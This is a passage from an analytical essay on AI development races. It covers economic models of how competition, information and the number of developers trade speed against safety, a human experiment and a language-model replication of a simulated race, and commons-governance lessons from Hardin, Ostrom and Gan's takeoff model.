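Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by taking enough risks. If *µ* is 10, a team gains at most 1 point by dropping every precaution, which is rarely enough to make up for a lack of skill.

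Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three situations: every team's skill is public, each team knows only its own skill, or no team knows any skill, including its own. They thought the third was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

### How much safety a lead can buy

When all skills are public, the danger depends on the lead of the best team over the next one. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, and then its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking pays when

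*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake it, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 before the second team would gain by undercutting it. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. The table shows the same lead at three levels of enmity.

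| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The size of the lead matters just as much. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.4 and 80% with a lead of 0.1. Diffusion can therefore make a careful leader less safe even if followers release nothing dangerous, because they only need to come close enough to threaten its lead.

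Enmity had no such effect in the forum post's game. Fear of a rival's victory couldn't turn that game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides could decline to build and then neither would lose, whereas in this game some team always finishes.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But sharing technology may also reduce the lead. If it halves both the enmity and the lead, *d*/*e* in their formula stays the same and safety does not improve. They also suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, which amounts to raising *µ*.

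### More teams and more information

The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If the skills of *n* teams are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), or a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

If no team knows any skill, all the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

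*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own skill *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so less skilled teams take more risk. Both formulas cap *s* at complete safety. The next table applies both, along with the formula for public skills, at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 6 | 5 teams, *µ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
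| No skills | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Complete ignorance is the safest situation in every column. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, public skills can be safer than private ones, as in the columns where *µ* is 1. This is an exception to the broader claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know.

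When skill matters more, it becomes safer for each team to know only its own skill level. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If skill levels are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but private knowledge again produces an exception. In the columns where *µ* is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because a larger group is more likely to include a highly skilled team that can win safely.

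Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public capabilities are generally safer than private ones, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead in the final score guarantees victory, which may explain why they are more pessimistic about openness. The public case probably best matches today's AI industry, since companies advertise their test scores and outsiders rank the models, though companies know much less about one another's unreleased models.

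The model's simplifications affect its figures. It treats each unit of safety as a loss of one unit of speed, although some safety work also makes a product more useful. Each team also chooses only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions directly slow a team down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

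If an industry has 60 units of resources, two firms with 30 units each will spend a smaller share on speed than six firms with 10 units each. Dividing the same resources among more firms therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely once it arrives.

As more firms compete, the growing danger reduces the value of winning, which becomes negative beyond a critical number of firms. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, explained why firms still race. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

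Suppose, for example, that safe AGI is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Value of winning | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 4 | 30% | 5 | −30 |
| 6 | 40% | −10 | −40 |

With six firms, the winner would be better off if nobody reached AGI. But each firm still values winning 30 more than losing, so each keeps racing. Tan finds the same trap for two states deciding when to deploy. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding competitors can push an industry into this trap.

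This may explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build AGI. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide rules partly out of self-interest, because they would relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. A firm could also have other motives, such as keeping out new competitors.

### Why extra resources can help or harm

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can use the extra resources to increase safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, the extra resources raise that risk.

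Suppose a firm spends 6 units on speed and 4 on safety, and the danger depends on how much it spends on safety. If it receives 4 more units and divides them equally, its safety spending rises to 6 and the danger falls. But its rivals have received more too. If the firm expects them all to speed up, it may spend the 4 new units on speed and move another unit there from safety, leaving only 3 for safety. The change at the critical number probably occurs because firms beyond it race mainly to avoid losing to someone else, so a faster rival gives them a stronger reason to hurry.

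Cheaper training can bring in more firms, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and increase each firm's resources, which they call the performance effect. In a small industry, the performance effect could make AGI safer. But if the access effect brings in enough new firms, cheaper training starts to make AGI more dangerous.

Limits on computing power could likewise backfire in an industry with few firms by leaving them less to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But it would be hard to know when this advice applies, because the critical number of firms depends on how much AGI is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be. Counting the companies at the frontier isn't enough to tell whether the industry is above or below that number.

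The economists also find that one firm can sometimes make everyone better off by convincingly committing to a slower and safer path, because its competitors should then slow down too. Convincing them is difficult if the firm can rewrite its own policy. Karnofsky expected some developers just behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity rather than slow down.

A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. In the model, this can offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. Switzerland is working on a similar idea, according to UChicago Harris. But a cautious public project also adds a competitor, so it helps only if its good influence outweighs the added competitive pressure.

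### Models in which competition does less harm

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different result about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) studies players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. One possible reason is that a player competing against nine others is less likely to win than a player competing against one, so it gives up less by backing away from danger.

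In equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level can be an equilibrium. This resembles the release of a dangerous model, where the least cautious developer decides for everyone, except that in this game the other players also act as recklessly as the most reckless one.

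Competition can even slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. If being first brings a large advantage, competing firms deploy too early. But a firm may also wait for a rival to try a risky product first, so that it can learn from the result without taking the risk itself, and too few firms then enter the market.

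Choi and colleagues find that early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related. Some forms of diffusion could therefore make early deployment more likely, since a follower that trains on a leader's outputs or copies its methods is likely to end up with a similar model.

These models give different answers about whether an extra competitor adds danger, depending on their assumptions about the prize and the risk. Their results are more consistent in showing that a reward for being first can make rivals accept danger they would otherwise avoid, but none of the models can show that real people respond this way.

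### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people compete in such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each participant played as a company competing against one other participant's company to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or both players shared them if they were tied.

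Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in six out of ten rounds had a 36% risk. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The loser of the race kept the earnings from each round.

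Even the highest maximum setback risk, 90%, left a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. If two players chose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, except that one chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize by half a step. The player's setback risk would be only 10%, and their expected payoff would rise from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The difference was −0.03 by Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

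The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played. That group chose Unsafe more often than the others, with a *d* of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group. These differences are fairly small and only just statistically significant. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regression results both show that the low-risk 10% group was less cautious.

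The rival's previous choice predicted behaviour better, and players responded to it in the way a cascade requires. In a simple regression that also took the player's opening move into account, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

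The size of this response is uncertain. The preregistered analysis allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, when a player was level with their rival and had last chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were only about a third higher after the rival chose Unsafe, and this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

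### How strong the falling-behind effect is

The experiment's title refers to its finding about losing players. This effect depended on what happened in the previous round. The regression coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player was behind.

| Previous round | Change in odds per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | +8% |
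| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Falling behind thus went with more risk-taking mainly after both players had chosen Safe. Even that result is only just significant when the regression includes the player's opening move (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves that move out (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler regression that ignores the differences between the rows, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often than those behind, but the difference was not significant. Players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead because of it, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

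Other research makes the effect more plausible. In earlier contest experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Roussel and colleagues' model also predicts that a laggard may race while the leader pauses. The new experiment adds only weak support because the researchers looked for the effect after their main predictions had failed.

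The experiment also does not show that competition itself made people act less safely, because every participant competed against a rival for a prize and there were no solo players to compare them with.

The experiment's results also fit poorly with the idea that players calculate their best strategy. At the usual settings, a simulation of players who copy more successful strategies predicted Unsafe play about 98% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, but only about 2% when it was 90%. The participants in the experiment showed no such drop. The simulation matched the data only when its players responded weakly to differences in payoff and often changed strategy at random.

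### What language models did in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people, and used a statistical model to see which facts about the race best predicted each group's later choices. The table shows the results for people and six of the seven models.

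| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Difference in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did but responded little to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe far less often than people but, like them, responded mainly to its rival. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. It played against another copy of itself, so the two usually made the same choice, which gave the misleading impression that it was responding to its rival.

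People varied much more in how they played than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

Models made Unsafe choices more often when a short instruction in the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly averse to it. The increase ranged from 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of what it would do under another description, and even weaker evidence of what an executive would do.

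Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with each extra player, so this is not a clean test of theories about how the number of competitors affects safety.

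Position again mattered for some players and not others. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84% and 87%.

A model may also play the game without understanding it. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. Stronger models may not fail in these ways, but the results show why plausible moves don't prove that a model understood the race.

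### From players to companies

The experiment with people is the more useful of the two for judging companies, because it shows that some people respond to a rival's risk-taking even when the risk to themselves is substantial. But the participants decided alone, online, within minutes and for a small payment, whereas a company's board, safety staff, customers or regulators may object to a dangerous shortcut. A company can also talk to its rivals, which the participants could not.

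The most important difference is who bears the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A catastrophe from advanced AI would also hurt careful rivals and people outside the race. The experiment therefore can't show whether players would hold back to spare others or give up on caution because it no longer protected them.

The game's payoffs show how much this could matter. Suppose each player sticks to one choice throughout an average race, and the maximum risk is 60%. The first column of figures below follows the experiment's rules. In the other two, a setback wipes out both players' earnings. If both players choose Unsafe, the middle column gives them separate risks, either of which can ruin both, and the last column gives them a single shared risk of 60%.

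| Expected payoff to one player | Setback hits one player | Hits both, separate risks | Hits both, single risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Both always Unsafe | 27.2 | 10.9 | 27.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Confidence in the rival needed to play Safe** | **68%** | **46%** | **71%** |

Between these two strategies, the game is a stag hunt in every column. The last row uses Askell and colleagues' rule to show how sure a player must be that the other will hold back. When the players share the danger, restraint becomes easier if a second careless player increases that danger, because joining the race is then much worse. If a second careless player adds no danger, restraint becomes slightly harder, because a careful player suffers from the rival's setback without having had a chance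 at the prize.

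## Catastrophe risk as a commons, and the separate pull of the prize

If an accident at one developer can ruin all the others, every developer depends on a low total risk of catastrophe, which none of them owns. Each limit that a developer drops raises that risk a little and so depletes the good they share. Economists and ecologists call a shared good of this kind a commons, and have mostly studied it in pastures, fisheries and forests.

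### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 paper "The Tragedy of the Commons" took its main example from lectures William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in 1833. Herders graze cattle on a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow gets the cow's full value, but all the herders share the loss of grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows after the damage outgrows the benefit, and together they ruin the pasture.

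Suppose an AI firm that drops a limit earns 3 and causes harm of 10, spread equally across all the firms in the industry.

| Number of firms | Harm to the firm that drops its limit | Its net result from doing so | What every firm does | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | Keeps the limit | 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | Keeps the limit | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | +0.5 | Drops it | −28 |
| 5 | 2 | +1 | Drops it | −35 |

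If all five firms drop their limits, they gain 15 in total and cause harm of 50. Each ends up 7 worse off than if all had kept their limits, even though dropping its own limit made each firm 1 better off. In general, a firm drops a limit when its gain *g* is greater than *h*/*N*, its share of the resulting harm *h* among *N* firms, but doing so makes the firms jointly worse off whenever *g* is less than *h*.

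Each of the five firms in this example gains 1 by dropping its limit whether or not the others keep theirs, so one firm's decision to drop its limit does not trigger the same decision in the others. Diffusion undermines restraint here by adding firms. When a fourth firm arrives, the share of the harm that each of the other three bears falls below 3, and all three have a reason to drop their limits at the same time.

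Hardin later described a different process in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. One selfish user first gains a competitive advantage over the restrained ones, and some of them then give up their restraint because they see that they are losing out. For that to happen, the first user's move has to change the others' payoffs. The first firm to drop a limit might take its rivals' customers, or it might leave less to protect. Suppose two firms share any harm equally, and the first dropped limit does harm of 10 but the second adds only 5. A firm that would gain between 2.5 and 5 by dropping its limit would not go first, since it would bear 5, but it would go second, since it would then bear only 2.5 more. This is the marginal-risk argument again, applied after another firm has already done some of the damage.

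The table counts only harm to the firms, so its numbers would stay the same even if each dropped limit also did harm of 90 to the public. Even a monopoly may drop its limit when outsiders bear some of the harm. If a single firm bore 2 of the harm of 10 and the public bore 8, the firm would drop its limit to earn 3. Merging the firms therefore helps only with the harm that falls inside the industry.

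States in an arms race have a different motive, which is to outrank their rivals. Arms are worth having mainly because a rival has them, so a state whose rivals all disarmed would need fewer. A firm in the commons example has no wish to beat anyone. If its rivals vanished, it could still earn 3 by dropping its limit, and it would hold back only because it would now bear the whole harm of 10 itself.

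### Whether developers' interests really diverge

The example leaves out some costs that a firm can't pass on to others. If lawsuits and lost trust would cost a firm 1.5 on average, each of the five firms would end up 0.5 worse off by dropping its limit, so all would keep their limits.

But the costs of AI often fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Askell and colleagues give the example of a biased program for assessing defendants before trial, which is more likely to hurt the defendants than the court that bought it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that a court could hardly hold any one company liable. Future generations can't penalise a company for harming them. Liability is weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to enforce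 a judgment.

Some people argue that private and collective interests don't diverge much in AI, because developers would also suffer in a catastrophe and would enjoy much of the benefit if things went well. They add that other forces already slow AI down, such as export controls, which burden the whole world while a few politicians take the credit. They also argue that companies would be lobbying for a limit on everyone if they really wanted one.

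The last of these points is weaker now, since the heads of the biggest companies endorsed slower development in September 2026 and Amodei has asked for a legal waiting period. An endorsement commits a company to little, but it is what someone caught in a commons problem would offer. The point about shared suffering is true but not decisive. Tan likewise distinguishes an AI catastrophe, which hits every racer, from ordinary pollution, which a factory can push entirely onto its neighbours. But the five firms in the example also suffer from what they do, and each firm's stake of 2 in its own restraint is too small to make it hold back. The sceptics may be right about the present, when a slower pace would also postpone benefits. But a developer close to building something it could not control might still want a year or two of testing that its rivals would not allow it.

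A higher risk of catastrophe can also weaken the motive to reduce it. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that people grow more impatient as the risk to humanity's survival rises, and so invest less in lowering it. Someone who sees a 20% chance each year that everything will end would expect only about a 33% chance of being around for a benefit five years away.

### Ostrom's evidence that users can govern themselves

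Hardin saw two solutions, government ownership and private property. In 1990, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users of a commons often find a third. Fishers, herders and irrigators in many countries had made their own rules, watched one another and punished cheats, and some of their arrangements had lasted for generations.

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes grasslands that stretch across Russia, China and Mongolia. Russia and China had put herders into state collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let herders keep their shared pastures and seasonal migrations. About three-quarters of the Russian grassland and more than a third of the Chinese had degraded, compared with a tenth of the Mongolian. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Hardin conceded that the commons in the original essay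 should have been described as "unmanaged". Hardin accepted that a managed commons may work or fail, but still thought that an unmanaged one was certain to end in ruin once demand outgrew it.

Laboratory experiments also support this. Ostrom and two economists, Roy Gardner and James Walker, gave groups of eight people tokens to invest, either at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. A group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource, but self-interested players would put in 64, and players who could not talk put in even more. Players who could meet face to face made promises that nobody could enforce, mostly kept them, and earned much more. Groups that chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the best possible result. The heads of AI companies know one another and can talk, at least when competition law allows it, so they are more like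 the later groups than the first.

Ostrom looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common. The table sets the main conditions against frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly met: few firms are at the frontier, but others follow within months |
| Users can see what other users do | Partly met: outsiders can test released models, but not unreleased ones |
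| Users can see what state the resource is in | Not met: nobody can measure the total risk reliably |
| Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them | Not met: the public bears much of the risk and has little say |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated cheating | Not met between companies |
| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Uncertain: competition law restricts agreements between rivals |
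| Local rules fit inside larger ones | Barely met: some national and state laws exist, but no binding international limit |

The small number of firms is the best reason for hope. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it makes frontier development fairly easy for the law to track without a large expansion of the state. Diffusion erodes this advantage. Ostrom and colleagues warn that when new users of a shared resource arrive quickly, they may not share the established users' rules or understanding of the resource. The established users feel threatened and may stop restraining themselves, or even join the rush to use up what is left. An AI company that faces a careless new competitor every few months is in much the same position.

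Measurement is a harder problem. Ostrom and colleagues note that resources such as ocean fish stocks are difficult to manage at any scale because people can't easily count them. The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to measure. Villagers can learn which rules work by trial and error, since a region has many pastures and a bad rule ruins only one. If a catastrophe at one AI company would hurt everybody, no unharmed group would be left to learn from it and improve the rules.

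Good management of a commons can still leave its users with a reason to race each other. Catch limits protected the halibut of the north Pacific for decades, but each crew did better by catching as much of the permitted total as it could before the others did. The resulting race wasted money, put fishers in danger and lowered the quality of the fish landed.

### Gan's model of the two forces

Gan's November 2026 paper separates these two problems for AI labs. The hazard externality, which is the danger a lab creates but leaves out of its own calculation, is the commons problem, and the contest effect is the halibut race.

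The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and each lab chooses a share for capability research that stays the same throughout.

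At any moment, a lab's work creates a hazard *λ*, the rate at which a catastrophe might occur:

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from a model of that capability while it is in use, *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research lowers the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore reduces risk by letting labs reach each level of capability knowing more, but adds risk by keeping them at each level longer. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

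If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps some value and one of them also wins the prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

Now let one lab consider a month's delay. Write *V* for the amount by which *H* would fall if all three labs delayed by a month. When one lab delays alone, *H* falls by only *V*/3, because the other two carry on as before. All three labs are safer as a result, but the lab counts only its own benefit. Its costs are 0.25% for receiving its money later and 2.5% for its poorer odds of winning the prize. It accepts the delay if

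*V*/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%, or *V* > 8.25%.

If a common rule delays all three labs together, *H* falls by the full *V* and no lab's odds change, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is above 0.25%. In the baseline, a month of delay is worth more when the labs are moving faster. They slow down until *V* is too low to make further delay worthwhile, and they slow down much more under a common rule than they would separately.

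| Situation | *V* at which labs stop slowing down | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

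Research continues even at a 0.06% share of computing power, because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than three times the computing power a racing lab uses for research at the start.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of that reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

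The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of delay needs that benefit to be three times as large before it outweighs the downsides, including losing ground in the contest. With either force alone, the labs would put less than 4% of their computing power into capability research.

These percentages also depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. At 25%, a common rule still reduces the danger to about 4%, but the contest's average share of the improvement falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality matters more.

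In Gan's model, labs that put the chance of catastrophe below about 12% would spend more than half of their computing power on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although they did not ask about a takeoff at full speed. A lab that shared the typical researcher's view might therefore race simply because it thought the danger was small. Because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, the model can't show that the prize is what drives real labs. It does show that impatience and shared risk would not be enough to explain labs racing this hard if they believed the chance of catastrophe was 75%.

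In the baseline, catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. A third lab raises these figures to 50% and 75%. With four labs, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability reaches 81%. Both forces grow because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

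### One lab's restraint

Suppose one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule without waiting for the others. Its rivals also slow down, from 50% research to 35%, because the restrained lab has practically left the contest and each now has one serious competitor instead of two. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and that reduction is about 27% of what the common rule would achieve. By the model's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

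A smaller sacrifice also achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

| Share for research | Probability of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | If all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up, provided they have room to. The threshold rises from three times with three labs to eight times with four. Karnofsky's worry that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity is therefore more plausible when there are many labs and each has only a small chance of the prize.

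Giving more computing power to safety has a limited effect too. If every lab must give safety 25% of its computing power instead of 5%, racing labs take computing power away from customers to raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability falls to about 4%. The White House accord, which provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed, would not slow the race in this model.

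### Why sharing every finding would slow the race

The model's most surprising result concerns openness. If every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, the labs share a single frontier, and a discovery by one moves all of them forward.

Publishing everything removes the contest, because no lab can get ahead. It also removes the hazard externality. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up keeps all the time it saves, while the others share the danger. When they publish everything, the others share the saved time too. Each lab then counts the same fraction of the total benefit as of the total danger, so the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone having to enforce it.

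This appears to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader becomes less careful as a follower gets closer. The difference is how complete the sharing is. If a follower has everything the leader has as soon as the leader has it, neither can threaten the other. Partial sharing may therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

Real open releases are late and partial. People can run and change a model using its published weights, but the weights don't include everything needed to build the next one. Even a short lag restores some of the contest. By Gan's formula, a lab four months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 40% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Private research outside the shared frontier also restores the incentive to hurry.

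Complete sharing would also reach people outside the race. In the model, catastrophe comes from labs losing control of their own AI, and attackers and foreign labs are left out. In practice, immediate publication would give attackers a new capability on the same day as defenders, ending the head start that restricted access can give defenders. It would also help foreign labs. Labs in one country could share only among themselves, but they would then need to keep foreign rivals out, and those rivals would have no reason to slow down.

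A rough calculation shows how much added misuse risk would outweigh the benefit of sharing. Suppose that a catastrophe through misuse would be as bad as losing control, that the two are independent, and that only openness creates the risk of misuse. If the risk of losing control is 75% with racing and 6% with complete sharing, sharing is safer overall unless it adds a misuse risk of more than about 73%. With Gan's lower figure of 25% for racing, the limit is about 22%. Both limits assume that sharing is complete and immediate. A late or partial release may bring all the misuse risk and little of the slowdown.

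### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gan calls the figures a scenario and does not present them as estimates for any real lab. Several depend heavily on the inputs.

| Assumption | Baseline | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | At 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69 |
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | At 36 months, with the same contest, racing carries a 66% risk |
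| Effect of a head start on the odds of winning | A year multiplies them by 2.5 | With half the sensitivity, racing carries a 49% risk |
| Prize as a share of what the labs have at stake | 50% | At 25%, racing carries a 49% risk |
| Longest delay that a common rule may impose | No limit | With a limit of 12 months, the rule lowers the risk only to 47% |

The last row matters most for policy. A 69-month takeoff means waiting more than four extra years, which governments and investors would find hard to accept, but a rule that delayed the labs by one year would still achieve about 40% of the full improvement.

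Other assumptions are built into the model's structure rather than set as numbers. A lab can't change speed when it sees a rival pulling ahead. The model leaves out revenue during the takeoff, the benefits people would get from better AI, and the harm they would suffer in a catastrophe. It also treats the danger as over when the takeoff ends, which assumes that an AI better than every human scientist, and still under control, would keep its successors safe.

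The case for delay depends mainly on safety research making progress during the extra months. Gan set the rate of that progress by assuming that a year's pause, with continued safety work, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research made no progress, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and there would be no reason to slow the labs down, even under a common rule.

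## When rivals can hold back, and what would bind them

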